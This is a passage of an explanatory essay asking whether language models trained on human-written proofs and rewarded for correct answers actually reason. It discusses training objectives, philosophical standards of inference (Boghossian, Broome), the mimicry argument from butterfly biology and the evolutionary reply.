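# Can Training on the Appearance of Reasoning Produce Reasoning? The Argument from Mimicry and the Argument from Evolution

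## The question, how language models are trained, and what counts as reasoning

A language model is a neural network that learns to write by predicting text. Its developers run it over an enormous body of existing writing and repeatedly adjust it until it is good at guessing how a passage continues. Further training turns the network into a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Much of what these systems write has the form of reasoning, with premises, intermediate steps and a conclusion. Because so much of their training consists of reproducing writing in that form, it is fair to ask whether they reason or only produce text that looks like reasoning.

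A language model trained on millions of written proofs might be given a statement with no known proof and write one in which mathematicians find no error. Did the model reason its way to the result, or did it produce something that looks like reasoning and also turned out to be correct? A case like this arose in May 2026, when an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* presents two views of such models. Sébastien Bubeck, of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the model "is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, prefers the hypothesis that such models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which is something between pattern matching and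 reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He does not dispute the proof, but he disagrees with Bubeck about how the model produced it.

Sceptics can compare such a model to a butterfly that evolved the wing pattern of a poisonous species but not its poison. Their opponents can point to humans, who came to do mathematics even though natural selection shaped their ancestors only for survival and reproduction.

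To use either comparison, we first need to specify what language model training selects for and what would count as reasoning in a model.

### What each stage of training selects

The network performs a long series of arithmetic operations. It consists of layers of simple units, the connections between units have numerical weights (also called parameters), and these weights determine the output for a given input. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are units of text that are each a word or part of one. The output is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a model that receives the first five words of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" may well rate "be" as the likeliest next token. To produce a text, the program picks a likely token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer sequence.

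Everything then hangs on how the weights get their values. The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers gather text and code on the scale of the internet, often trillions of words, and have the network predict each token from those before it. The quantity that they try to lower, the loss, is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁ to x_T are the T tokens of a passage that someone wrote, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The logarithm of a number near 1 is near 0, so a confident, correct guess adds almost nothing to the loss, while a low probability for the actual token adds a lot.

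Suppose a proof contains the four tokens "so n is even", and the model assigns them the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, each based on all the text before that token. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, 1.15, is the loss on these tokens. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting the model's weights, calculates whether a slight increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, and changes the weights accordingly. If after many such rounds the model gives "even" a probability of 0.4 and the other three probabilities stay the same, the loss falls to 0.80.

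The loss depends on which word the author wrote, not on whether n is even. If the author had mistakenly written "odd", the same arithmetic would have pushed the model towards "odd". The loss on "even" also falls by the same amount whether the network has kept track of the parity of n or has only learned that "even" is a common word in such places. (Whether that shortcut can keep working over trillions of words is contested.) So pretraining selects for resemblance to human writing in general, both sound and unsound.

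Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers then fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further, on a curated set of prompts with good responses. They normally use the same loss formula, computed on the demonstrated responses. Fine-tuning therefore still selects for resemblance, but to better writing. If the set contains only valid proofs, that is because of the people who chose the examples, since the loss does not measure whether a proof is valid.

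In the next stage, people rank several responses from the model, and developers adjust the weights to make responses of the kind people ranked highly more probable. Usually a second network learns to predict the rankings and replaces the human judges, who could not keep up with the volume. Such a training signal is an approval reward, meaning that it depends on whether a human or a model judges the output to be good. Developers are therefore selecting for whatever satisfies the judge. Millière and Buckner mention helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as norms that developers instil this way. Approval rarely differs from correctness for a two-line calculation, but it easily can for a ten-page proof, because a judge who overlooks a gap will rank the defective proof as high as a sound one, and perhaps higher if it reads better.

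Correctness becomes a proper part of training with reasoning models, which grew out of a prompting technique. In 2022 researchers noticed that a language model gives better answers to simple problems in logic and mathematics if the prompt includes worked examples, or even just the request to "think step by step". The text that a model writes between the question and the answer is called its trace, or chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write long traces before it answers, without being prompted to. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first.

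This further training usually relies on checked rewards, signals that depend on whether the answer passes an objective test. For example, the model might make eight attempts at a problem whose solution the developers know, with two ending in the right number. The developers then adjust the weights to make the tokens of those two attempts, including the traces, more probable and the tokens of the other six less probable. They repeat this over a great many problems. The method suits mathematics and programming well because it is possible to check whether a proof is correct or code runs.

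This stage of training rewards correct answers, even when the steps that led to them were wrong. If one of the two successful attempts contained two errors that happened to cancel, its steps get the same boost as the steps of the other. Developers can use a stricter check, such as Lean, a program that verifies a formal proof line by line and rejects it if any step is wrong. But this checks only the final proof the model produces, and the trace that came before it, with its false starts and guesses, usually goes unexamined. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for the AI company Anthropic and belonged to its original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training gives a model any incentive to write traces that match what goes on inside it.

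The phrase "trained on the appearance of reasoning" therefore describes only part of a current model's training. It is accurate for pretraining and for fine-tuning on demonstrations, half right for approval rewards, and wrong, or at least badly incomplete, for checked rewards. The companies keep the workings of their best models secret, so outsiders cannot say how much each stage contributed to the skill behind a new proof. Kambhampati thinks checked rewards change less than one might suppose. In his view, the model only needs to absorb enough examples of what the steps look like to imitate them on the way to a plausible result, which something else can then verify.

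Traces have a use apart from how they look. One run of the network is a fixed amount of computation, and some problems need more consecutive steps than a single run can hold. A model that writes down an intermediate result can use it as input on the next run, and Millière and Buckner report that this enables models to solve a larger class of problems, including inherently serial ones. They caution that a reasoning model may not rely on its written steps as heavily as a person does when she works through a proof on paper. The raw trace behind the unit distance proof is not public. OpenAI, which has not published raw traces since 2024, released a rewritten summary that two human experts made with the help of another of its models.

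### Three standards for reasoning

A complete record of the model's workings would not settle the question either, because people mean different things by "reasoning". Three standards are in use, called here the success standard, the process standard and the taking standard.

On the success standard, a system reasons if it reliably solves problems that are new to it. *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025), a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, comes close to this view. The post defines reasoning as a process, drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations. But because even a tiny program can emit strings that look like a chain of thought, it takes as the sign of reasoning that the chains help solve real tasks. The post compares reasoning to flight. Inventors once built machines with flapping wings because birds have them, but the aircraft that eventually flew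 worked differently. In the same way, the post treats human reasoning as one way to reason.

The success standard has the advantages that it can be applied without looking inside the system and does not favour brains. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as "reliably" and "not met before". A new problem may differ from a familiar one only in its numbers. Statisticians distinguish interpolation, which is prediction for cases well covered by the training examples, from extrapolation, which is prediction for cases with little or no such cover. The more careful sceptics hold that language models succeed at interpolation and falter at extrapolation. A system can also be right for the wrong reasons. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want right answers for right reasons so that they can trust the system, even when nobody can check the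 answer. A defender of the success standard can reply that a system with the wrong reasons will eventually fail on some new problem, so success over a wide enough range is assurance enough. That may be true, but actual tests cover only part of that range.

On the process standard, a system reasons if its conclusion results from intermediate states that stand in the right logical relations to one another and to the conclusion. Kambhampati presupposes something like this when he says that the models "probably are not learning the algorithm" that belongs to a reasoning process, despite their right answers. Millière and Buckner survey several attempts to make the standard precise. The philosopher Nicholas Shea's version uses generality as the test. A model may write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" because it has learned that one sequence, which doesn't help it with any other subject. By contrast,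 modus ponens, the rule that leads from p and "if p then q" to q, works in the same way whatever p and q are about. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also require the states to have a sentence-like structure and the rule to be a logical one geared to preserving truth. Buckner has defended a looser account, meant to accommodate animals, on which an inference can use maps or other rich representations and follow rules of thumb. The choice among these versions matters a good deal for a network whose internal states are long lists of numbers.

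The process standard applies to whatever states actually produce the answer, and these need not be the trace. A model could follow a sound procedure internally and write nonsense, or write a flawless derivation that played no part in producing its answer.

Another philosopher, Hilary Kornblith, has proposed that reasoning does not require logical relations, and that it is enough for representational states to interact on the basis of their content. He holds that the piping plover reasons, because it stops feigning a broken wing in front of an animal that it has learned is harmless. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, replies with the example of a gloomy person who thinks of all the suffering in the world whenever he notices how much fun he is having. The second thought responds to the content of the first, but he has inferred nothing. One could add the requirement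 that the first thought really support the second. Boghossian rejects that as well, because people often reason from premises that do not support their conclusions, and this must be reasoning in order to be bad reasoning. His point is also an objection to the strict form of the process standard. A defender would probably reply that the step must belong to a general procedure that is usually sound but can sometimes fail.

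Boghossian's own repair is the taking standard, or taking condition, under which a transition from p to q is an inference only if the thinker takes p to support q and arrives at q because of it. His stock example, from *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012), is a man who recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained last night the streets are wet, concludes that the streets are wet, and chooses his shoes accordingly. According to Boghossian, this man differs from the gloomy character because he takes his premises to support his conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason.

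Boghossian has several arguments for the condition. It explains why it is odd to say "Q, therefore P, but that inference is no good", since the speaker commits himself to the inference and then takes it back. It also explains what people signal with "so" and "therefore". In a language model, these words are very weak evidence that the condition is met, because a system that learned from human writing will use them where humans do, whether or not it meets the condition. Most importantly, the condition explains why we blame people for reasoning badly in a way we don't blame them for the associations that pop into their heads. Boghossian thinks this is because reasoning is something a person does.

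In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) surveys what people have called inference, from explicit argument through children and plovers to the visual system and the computer. He excludes machines on the ground that we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, but at most their designers, builders or users. This is an argument about how we treat machines, and it shows that they lack takings only if our practice is a good guide to whether they have them. Boghossian also concedes that nobody notices a state of taking in quick inferences like the one about the rain. He says that it must be there tacitly, as the rules for operating a telephone go on guiding someone who no longer thinks of them. But if takings can be tacit, it is hard to say how we could find out whether a given system has any. The 2019 chapter leaves the positive account of taking for another occasion.

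*Comments on Boghossian* (Broome 2012), by the Oxford philosopher John Broome, gives a clearer idea of what to look for. Broome proposes that to reason is to follow a rule, and that to follow a rule is to be disposed to act in a certain way and for the act to seem right. Someone who picks the number 125 at random and someone who gives it as the sum of 68 and 57 produce the same number, but the answer seems right relative to a rule only to the person who adds. The essential part of its seeming right is that she is open to correction, whether or not she has any feeling about it. She recognises that the answer could be wrong and that checking it makes sense, and she would drop it if it no longer seemed right when checked. The person who picked at random has nothing to check. Broome thinks that such a disposition can itself count as implicitly taking the premises to support the conclusion, so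 his reasoners satisfy Boghossian's condition without having to think about what they have reason to believe. A child who avoids the lines on the pavement, for example, follows a rule without supposing that there is a reason to.

The old objection to all this comes from Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid, (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But it doesn't accept the conclusion, (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, has Achilles write it down with the other premises, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs (D), that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and so on. By the end they have reached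 step one thousand and one, with several million more to come.

If taking one's premises to support one's conclusion amounts to believing something like C, then that belief is one more premise, and the thinker needs a further taking to get from the enlarged set to the conclusion. Boghossian distinguishes two regresses here. The first is about how a thinker gets into the state of taking, if only inference could put him there. Boghossian answers that in basic cases the thinker gets there by direct insight, simply seeing that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The second is about how the taking leads to the conclusion, if the thinker has to infer from it. Boghossian compares the thinker to a tennis player whose general intention to play a backhand when the ball comes to the left governs each stroke, with no inference in between. Broome, in *Responses*, answers the Tortoise by arguing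 that the disposition to follow the rule makes the process reasoning. He accepts that a belief that the premises imply the conclusion accompanies reasoning from beliefs, but says it no more makes the process reasoning than having two legs gives human beings the right to vote.

Others think the condition itself should be dropped. Wright (2012) concluded this in his reply to Boghossian. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge people ordinarily think they have gained by inference, and that it isn't needed to understand what inference is.

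Carroll's point applies to traces, whichever side one takes. A model can write the rule it is supposedly using into its trace, as Achilles wrote C into the notebook, but the rule is then just more text. Some process in the network still has to produce the next line from that text. Whether the model reasons depends on that process, so adding more explicit steps to the trace does not answer the question.

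### How the verdicts come apart

Boghossian remarks that one could imagine a creature with any transition at all wired into it, even one that leads in a single step from the Peano axioms, the basic assumptions of arithmetic, to Fermat's Last Theorem. Enlarge the example. Imagine a device with such leaps wired in for a vast range of arithmetical statements, so that for nearly any statement a mathematician cares to put to it, including ones that nobody has thought of before, it returns the correct verdict at once. It would be enormously useful, and it passes the success standard. It has no intermediate states, so it fails the process standard, and nothing in it takes the axioms to support anything. (A sufficiently large table of stored answers would be the limiting case.)

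An ordinary theorem-proving program meets the process standard, because it uses general rules to produce each line from earlier ones, but on Boghossian's view it infers nothing. A man who concludes from wet streets that it rained, when a street-sweeper has just gone by, fully meets the taking standard, though his conclusion is wrong and his premise does not prove it. So the standards cannot be ranked so that meeting one means meeting all those below it. By the taking standard, people reason in many cases where a machine does better without reasoning.

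By the success standard, the model that produced the new proof did well on a problem that was certainly new, but it has yet to be shown that it does so reliably. By the taking standard, the model does not reason if Boghossian is right about responsibility. On Broome's account, whether it reasons depends on whether an answer can seem right to a language model in his sense. Models do sometimes go back over an answer and withdraw it, which is at least the outward behavior he describes.

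Under the process standard, Bubeck and Kambhampati disagree about a fact. Both would grant that the steps of the written proof follow logically, but not that the model produced it by going through internal states in the same logical order, rather than by something closer to retrieval. Which of these happened is a question about the inside of the network, and no definition will settle it. Training does not settle it directly either. At every stage, the training signal depends on what the model writes, not on the internal states that led the model to write it. If the model does have a reasoning process, selection on outputs alone must have produced it.

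## The argument that systems trained on appearances are mimics

Selecting for an outward sign sometimes produces only the sign. A gopher snake shakes its tail in dry brush so that it looks and sounds like a rattlesnake, but its bite is not venomous. Sceptics suspect that training on outputs has similarly given language models the signs of reasoning without the reasoning. The most careful statement of this suspicion is an argument about consciousness, and it must be adapted somewhat before it applies to reasoning.

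### Mimics, models and receivers

In 1862 the English naturalist Henry Walter Bates explained why some harmless Amazonian butterflies look like foul-tasting species. Birds learn to avoid the foul-tasting butterflies, so they also avoid harmless ones with the same wing pattern. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry. In Müllerian mimicry, two or more species share a warning pattern and all of them taste foul. Eating any one of them teaches a bird to avoid them all, so each species loses fewer members while the birds are learning.

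Both kinds depend on how the birds react. The viceroy, a North American butterfly, has a light form that resembles the monarch and a dark form, found in Florida, that resembles the queen butterfly. *Mimicry-related Predation on Two Viceroy Butterfly (Limenitis archippus) Phenotypes* (1998) describes an experiment in which captive blackbirds that had already met queens avoided the dark viceroys. Birds that had met monarchs avoided the light ones, though less strongly.

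The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) draw a general definition of mimicry from cases like this in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. The monarch is the model, and its wing pattern is an observable feature (S1) that normally indicates a further feature, toxicity (F). The viceroy has a wing pattern (S2) that resembles S1. The bird, the receiver, treats S1 as a sign of F. The viceroy counts as a mimic if the bird's reaction to the resemblance explains S2 better than any toxicity of the viceroy's own does.

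Mimicry in this sense is stricter than copying. If you follow someone's steps across a stream to keep your feet dry, you copy them, but the explanation of what you do doesn't involve a receiver. A child who repeats a new word is usually not a mimic either, since she says it because she has grasped what it refers to. But a mimic need not fool anybody, since a parrot's owner knows that the parrot is not a person. A mimic may also have F itself.

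Schwitzgebel and Pober begin their artificial cases with a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on. A person who says "hello" normally intends to greet someone, and the toy makes the sound because children hear it as a greeting. They think a chatbot has the same structure when it tells a user that the capital of California is Sacramento. A person who writes this normally knows it, but the pretrained network writes it because people have written it and because developers wanted output that readers could interpret. The network's answer depends on the actual capital only through what people have written, so different texts would have led to a different answer even if the capital were the same.

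With these definitions the argument takes three steps:

1. When something is a mimic, its having S2 is not normally sufficient grounds for inferring that it has F.
2. An important range of AI systems are consciousness mimics. They have features modelled on human ones, for receivers who treat those features in humans as signs of consciousness.
3. So we cannot infer that these systems are conscious from features that would indicate consciousness in a human being.

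The conclusion is about what a certain kind of evidence can support, and it leaves open whether any of the systems is conscious. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, gives the analogy of a zoo visitor who sees a striped, horse-shaped animal. Normally she can conclude that it is a zebra. If she learns that the keepers only want something good enough to delight naive visitors, she has to allow that it may be a mule with painted stripes, though it could still be a zebra.

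### The same argument about reasoning

The argument can be rebuilt with reasoning in place of consciousness. People are still the model organism, S1 is the arguments and proofs they write, and F is the reasoning that normally produces them. S2 is the similar text that a language model writes, and the receiver is whoever reads it. The premises are that written proofs are not sufficient grounds for attributing reasoning to a mimic and that language models are mimics when they write proofs. The conclusion is that we cannot infer from their proofs that they reason.

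How well the argument from mimicry works depends on the standard for reasoning. Mimicry requires a gap between the sign and the further feature. On the success standard, a long enough run of correct solutions to new problems leaves almost nothing further to infer, so the argument can block only the inference from a few solutions to many. The process standard leaves a gap because the further feature concerns the internal states that led to the text. The taking standard also leaves a gap, probably a wider one.

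A proof also differs from a greeting in that someone can check it. Imitating human writing explains why a system's proof looks like a human one. It explains why the proof is correct only if the human writing already contains that proof or something close to it, as it does for a textbook theorem. No human text contained a solution to the unit distance problem, so the correctness of that proof needs some further explanation. The explanation might be reasoning, or it might be the approximate retrieval that Kambhampati describes, perhaps with many failed attempts and a good way of discarding them.

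The two counterfactuals about Sacramento are also weaker here. The second does not apply to mathematics, because 91 could not have been prime while the textbooks stayed the same. The first is true of people as well as networks. A child in Norway who learned the American state capitals from an atlas would have given a different answer if the atlas had been different, and we still say that she knows the capital of California. A better question for reasoning is whether a model would notice a slip in a proof if every book contained it, since pretraining by itself rewards repeating the slip.

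The largest change concerns what other evidence there could be. *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024), an earlier version published as a blog post, claimed that any other argument for a machine's consciousness will be highly contentious for the foreseeable future, and concluded that we are therefore not justified in attributing consciousness to the mimic at all. The claim is plausible for consciousness, since there is no agreed theory of what consciousness requires, but it is much less plausible for reasoning. People also disagree about what reasoning requires, but once researchers have chosen a version of the process standard, they can look inside a network for the states it requires. They can also set problems that a mere copier should fail. So the rebuilt argument gives us a reason to look for better evidence, and there is some prospect of finding it.

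### What a good proof is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a proof loses in value when we learn that its author is a mimic. Let R be the hypothesis that a system reasons, N the hypothesis that it does not, and G the observation that it has produced a good proof. Then

P(R | G) = P(G | R) P(R) / [P(G | R) P(R) + P(G | N) P(N)]

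Suppose, using invented numbers, that R and N each have a prior probability of 0.5 and that a reasoner would produce the proof with probability 0.9. If nothing in the system's history gave it a way to produce proofs without reasoning, a non-reasoner might produce it with probability 0.01. The probability that the system reasons, given the proof, is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.005), or about 0.99.

Next suppose that developers trained the system to copy proofs, and that a non-reasoner with this training would produce a good proof with probability 0.6. The probability that the system reasons is now only 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. The proof and the prior are the same as before, so the probability is lower only because a non-reasoner was more likely to produce the proof.

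The training history weakens the evidence, but the proof still raises the probability that the system is a reasoner from 0.5 to 0.6. The proof would provide no evidence only if copiers produced good proofs as often as reasoners do.

A second test can restore the lost confidence if copiers usually fail it. Suppose a reasoner passes with probability 0.9 and a copier with probability 0.05. If the system passes, the probability that it reasons rises from 0.60 to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.02), or about 0.96. If it fails, the probability falls to about 0.14. The 0.05 must be the chance that a copier passes *given that* it has already produced the first proof. Another theorem from the same textbook would not work as the second test, because a copier that had absorbed the first would probably have absorbed the second as well.

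Teachers reason this way about their students. A student who writes out Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes may understand it or may have memorised it, so teachers set exam problems that the class has not seen. They can do this without having a low opinion of students, because the proof is easy to memorise.

Nobody knows the numbers for a real language model, and much of the dispute is about them. "Copying" can mean anything from reciting a stored passage to recombining steps from thousands of proofs. A sceptic who uses the narrow sense will find it hard to explain how a model produces a new and correct proof. She can explain more with the wide sense, but a system that copies in that sense starts to look like one that applies general rules to new cases, which might well be reasoning on the process standard.

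### The room, the octopus and the parrot

The philosopher John Searle raised a similar worry in a 1980 thought experiment, decades before ChatGPT. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an enormous rulebook. People outside pass in Chinese characters, and the person follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. To the people outside, the replies are indistinguishable from a Chinese speaker's. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise follow a program and give all the right answers without understanding anything.

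The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole may understand Chinese. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro adds that people understand language although no single neuron does. Even if Searle is right about understanding, the Chinese room is a doubtful argument against machine reasoning, because he left open what the rulebook contains. If it only lists questions and their answers, nothing in the room reasons by the process standard. If its rules derive each conclusion from intermediate results by general steps, the room may well meet that standard, even though the man does not know what the conclusions are about.

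In a later thought experiment about learning from text, which Schwitzgebel retells, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine two people stranded on separate islands who talk over a cable while an octopus listens in. After observing enough of their messages, the octopus cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It may pass for that person for a while. But it has never seen an island or a coconut, so when the other islander asks for help building a coconut catapult, it can offer only "great idea!" or suggestions that make no physical sense.

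Unlike the Chinese room, the octopus example includes a prediction about what a learner of this kind will get wrong. Schwitzgebel notes that later language models have done surprisingly well on seemingly novel tasks of the sort the octopus was supposed to fail, though he thinks it remains open what their failures reveal. The example is also about words for physical things. A system that has never encountered a coconut may misunderstand "coconut", but it is less clear what it would need to encounter to reason about prime numbers.

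In 2021 Bender and three colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase that became the slogan of the sceptical view. They meant that the models stitch word sequences together according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". Gilestro thinks this reasonably described the models of the time, such as GPT-2, but objects to people who still apply it unchanged.

Schwitzgebel and Pober add to the slogan an account of why a parrot's words are poor evidence. They also mention Alex, a parrot trained by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, whose words were good evidence. Alex said "four corner paper" in the presence of square pieces of paper, and they count this as an ordinary signal. So even with parrots, one has to find out what explains the particular utterance.

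### Mimics that have the real thing

Ritland and Brower (1991), in *The viceroy butterfly is not a batesian mimic*, found that viceroys are as unpalatable as monarchs and significantly more unpalatable than queens from Florida. Textbooks had for decades presented the viceroy as a tasty butterfly in the colours of a poisonous one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Research Exposes Myth on Butterfly Coloring* (1991), Ritland and Brower tore the wings off the butterflies and fed the bodies to red-winged blackbirds. Ritland (1991), in *Unpalatability of viceroy butterflies (Limenitis archippus) and their purported mimicry models*, reports that the birds ate 98 per cent of the abdomens of ordinary edible butterflies whole, against 65 per cent for queens and 40 per cent for viceroys, and rejected nearly a third of the viceroys after a single peck.

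The textbooks had made the opposite mistake to the one the mimicry argument warns against. They had assumed that because the viceroy was a mimic, it lacked the poison. The experiment corrected this by removing the wings, so that the birds could react only to the taste. A comparable test for a language model would be one where resembling human text doesn't help.

Prudic, Timmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Mimicry in viceroy butterflies is dependent on abundance of the model queen*, surveyed eight sites in Florida. In the south, where they caught about 37 queen butterflies an hour, viceroys had weak chemical defences and were fairly palatable. In the north, where they caught about one queen in eight hours, viceroys were much better defended, although the willows that their caterpillars eat were chemically the same in both regions. Praying mantises learned to avoid northern viceroys after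 about 4 trials and remembered for 15 days. With southern viceroys, they took about 10 trials and remembered for 6 days.

Prudic and colleagues suggest that the viceroy began as a harmless mimic and evolved its own poison where there were too few queens to protect it. This is a conjecture, because they found a correlation and did not measure selection directly, but it fits a remark by the entomologist Richard Vane-Wright about the 1991 result. He thought an unprotected species was more likely to develop its own defences than merely to imitate another species, because a harmless mimic has no defence if a predator attacks it anyway. Some mimics do seem to have remained harmless, however. *Evaluating an Alleged Mimic of the Monarch Butterfly* reports that captive birds readily ate the Mexican pine white, another supposed imitator of the monarch.

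None of this refutes Schwitzgebel and Pober, who say that a mimic may have F. They imagine that the easiest way for a butterfly to get the monarch's colours might have been to make a toxic chemical, and they allow that language models may sometimes succeed in mimicry by acquiring internal states like ours. But anyone who claims that a particular mimic has F needs either direct evidence of F or an argument that S2 requires F.

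Searle also argued, in 1984, that a simulation of a mind is not a mind, just as a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. Whether this extends to reasoning depends on what reasoning is. A storm wets people because it is made of air and water, and a program contains neither. But adding up a column of figures is getting from the figures to their sum by suitable steps, so a program that simulates a clerk doing this, including the carrying, has added up the column. On the process standard, reasoning is like addition. On Boghossian's version of the taking standard, it may be more like the storm, because he requires a thinker who is responsible for the inference, and going through the right steps does not guarantee that there is one.

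Simulating a process also differs from mimicking its products. A weather program simulates a storm by calculating its pressure and wind hour by hour. Pretraining only requires a network to match text that people wrote, including any steps they wrote down. If a network did simulate a person's reasoning as the program simulates a storm, it would have intermediate states corresponding to the person's, and so would largely meet the process standard. The sceptic's main worry should therefore be that a language model does not simulate reasoning at all.

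Schwitzgebel and Pober concede that a model is no longer a pure mimic when developers reward it for correct answers or successful actions. This concession matters more for reasoning than for consciousness. They still apply the argument to current language models because they think pretraining is the main reason these models produce humanlike text at all. They say the argument will no longer apply if developers someday train systems primarily through success in the world. Schwitzgebel says it never applied to the pocket calculator, which engineers designed to follow arithmetic, or to AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and could beat the best human players by 2016.

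Reasoning models are somewhere between a pure mimic and AlphaGo because the receiver's role varies across their training. During pretraining, no reader reacts to the output, and readers matter only because the developers have them in mind. An approval reward makes a fallible judge part of the training, so this stage is most like the case of the butterfly and the bird. A program that checks proofs does not judge a proof by its appearance. It is like a bird that bites every butterfly, against which a harmless butterfly's pattern gives no protection.

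This check usually doesn't cover the trace, so the trace could still be mimicry even if the answer is not. That is one reason researchers have trained models on deliberately meaningless traces.

### Scepticism that no evidence could change

Gilestro accepts that people may doubt machines, but he objects that those who dismiss a performance as "mere mimicry" often cannot name any evidence that would change their minds. In the trap his title refers to, someone starts out convinced that a certain kind of being cannot have some capacity, meets behaviour that would count as evidence of the capacity in anyone else, and reclassifies the behaviour as imitation to avoid giving up the conviction.

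One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poems became known on both sides of the Atlantic. In 1772 eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her to find out whether she had written them, and attested that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but could not produce a poet. Gilestro thinks no poem she could have written would have changed Jefferson's verdict. He stresses that only the form of the error is the same in the case of language models.

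He offers seven tests for recognising the trap. Failing any one of the first three is enough:

- **Falsifiability:** can the sceptic say what evidence would change her mind?
- **Invisible absence:** does she claim that some unobservable quality is missing?
- **Ontological precedence:** does her conclusion follow from what the system is, whatever it does?

The other four describe moves that may be fair in a single case but become suspicious when someone relies on them wholesale:

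- **Consistency:** would she apply the same standard to humans?
- **Goal-posts:** has she changed the criteria after a system met them?
- **Mechanism:** is her objection about how the system does something rather than what it does?
- **Contamination:** does she treat having learned from examples as a disqualification?

He condenses the first three into a challenge. If language models go on improving until they match or exceed human experts, even on unfamiliar problems, and researchers find increasingly sophisticated representations inside them, at what point would the sceptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? Her answer must describe a test that someone could run and that would also count in favour of a human or an animal that passed it. She must commit to the test before the results come in.

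The Bayesian example shows what is wrong with failing the challenge. Suppose a sceptic says that real reasoning requires some essence, and that a system with the essence would behave exactly like a system without it and look exactly the same inside. Every observation is then equally probable on both hypotheses, so none can change her probability. A less obvious way to fail is to agree in advance that a copier would pass the second test with probability 0.05, and then decide after the system passes that the figure should have been 0.6. That correction can be legitimate, for example if the answers turn out to have been in the training text, but without such a discovery the sceptic is just protecting her verdict.

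The careful form of the mimicry argument does not fail in either way. Schwitzgebel and Pober state what kinds of argument would establish F, and a proponent of the version about reasoning can name actual tests. The argument can also be consistent, since examiners reason the same way about students. It relies on how the system came about, but Gilestro himself accepts this as evidence and asks only how much it can show once other evidence accumulates. In the example, the training history counts for less each time the system passes a test that a copier would probably have failed.

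Gilestro's mechanism test is harder to accept for reasoning. He defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, which is close to the success standard. If reasoning is a matter of what a system achieves, objecting to how the system achieves it does look like an evasion. But on the process standard, whether a system reasons depends on how it produces its results. A sceptic can meet Gilestro's challenge by saying which internal process she is looking for and what would show that a network has it, even if she is unimpressed by every proof the network writes.

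He discusses seven kinds of scepticism that can survive the evidence about what language models do. One holds that meaning requires a body, and another that it requires taking part in social practices. He regards both as legitimate but mostly about something other than functional intelligence. Two others are that language models have no goals of their own and that benchmarks may reward fluency and test-taking skill. He accepts these as criticisms of particular systems and methods, but thinks they could in principle be answered.

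He treats the remaining three doubts as relevant and still unsettled. The first is that a model's words have no connection to the things they stand for. The second is that a model may conform to norms of correctness without recognising them as norms. The third is that training on next-token prediction may produce a simulator of discourse rather than a participant in it. This third doubt is the closest to the mimicry argument, and it depends on how far a training objective determines what kind of thing the training produces.

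## The reply that natural selection never aimed at reasoning either

To worry that next-token prediction can produce only a simulator of discourse is to infer what a system is from what its training rewarded. The usual reply is that the same inference would give the wrong answer about human beings:

1. Natural selection kept inherited traits according to their effects on survival and reproduction, and this criterion does not mention reasoning.
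2. Natural selection produced human beings, and human beings reason.
3. So a selection process can produce reasoning even if its criterion does not mention reasoning.
4. So we cannot conclude that a language model does not reason merely because its training objective does not mention reasoning.

Chance also spreads some inherited traits, but this does not affect the argument, since chance has no aim either. A sceptic also cannot easily reject the second premise by choosing a stricter standard for reasoning. People solve unfamiliar problems, sometimes by steps that follow logically, and Boghossian and Broome developed the taking standard from examples of people.

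### "Just" a next-token predictor

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the reply against people who say a language model is "just" a next-token predictor and so cannot think, reason or understand. By that logic, they answer, humans are "just next-child producers". They call the comparison facetious and use it to expose the assumption that a simple objective must produce a simple system.

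They concede that the two cases differ. The environment in which our ancestors evolved may have been richer than online text, and competition for resources may have given them intermediate goals that favoured cognition more than next-token prediction does. But a network might acquire such goals by modelling the purposes of the people who wrote the training text, since this should help it predict the text better. For example, a mathematician who has just dealt with the case where n is even will probably turn to the case where n is odd, and a network that keeps track of what she is trying to prove can predict this.

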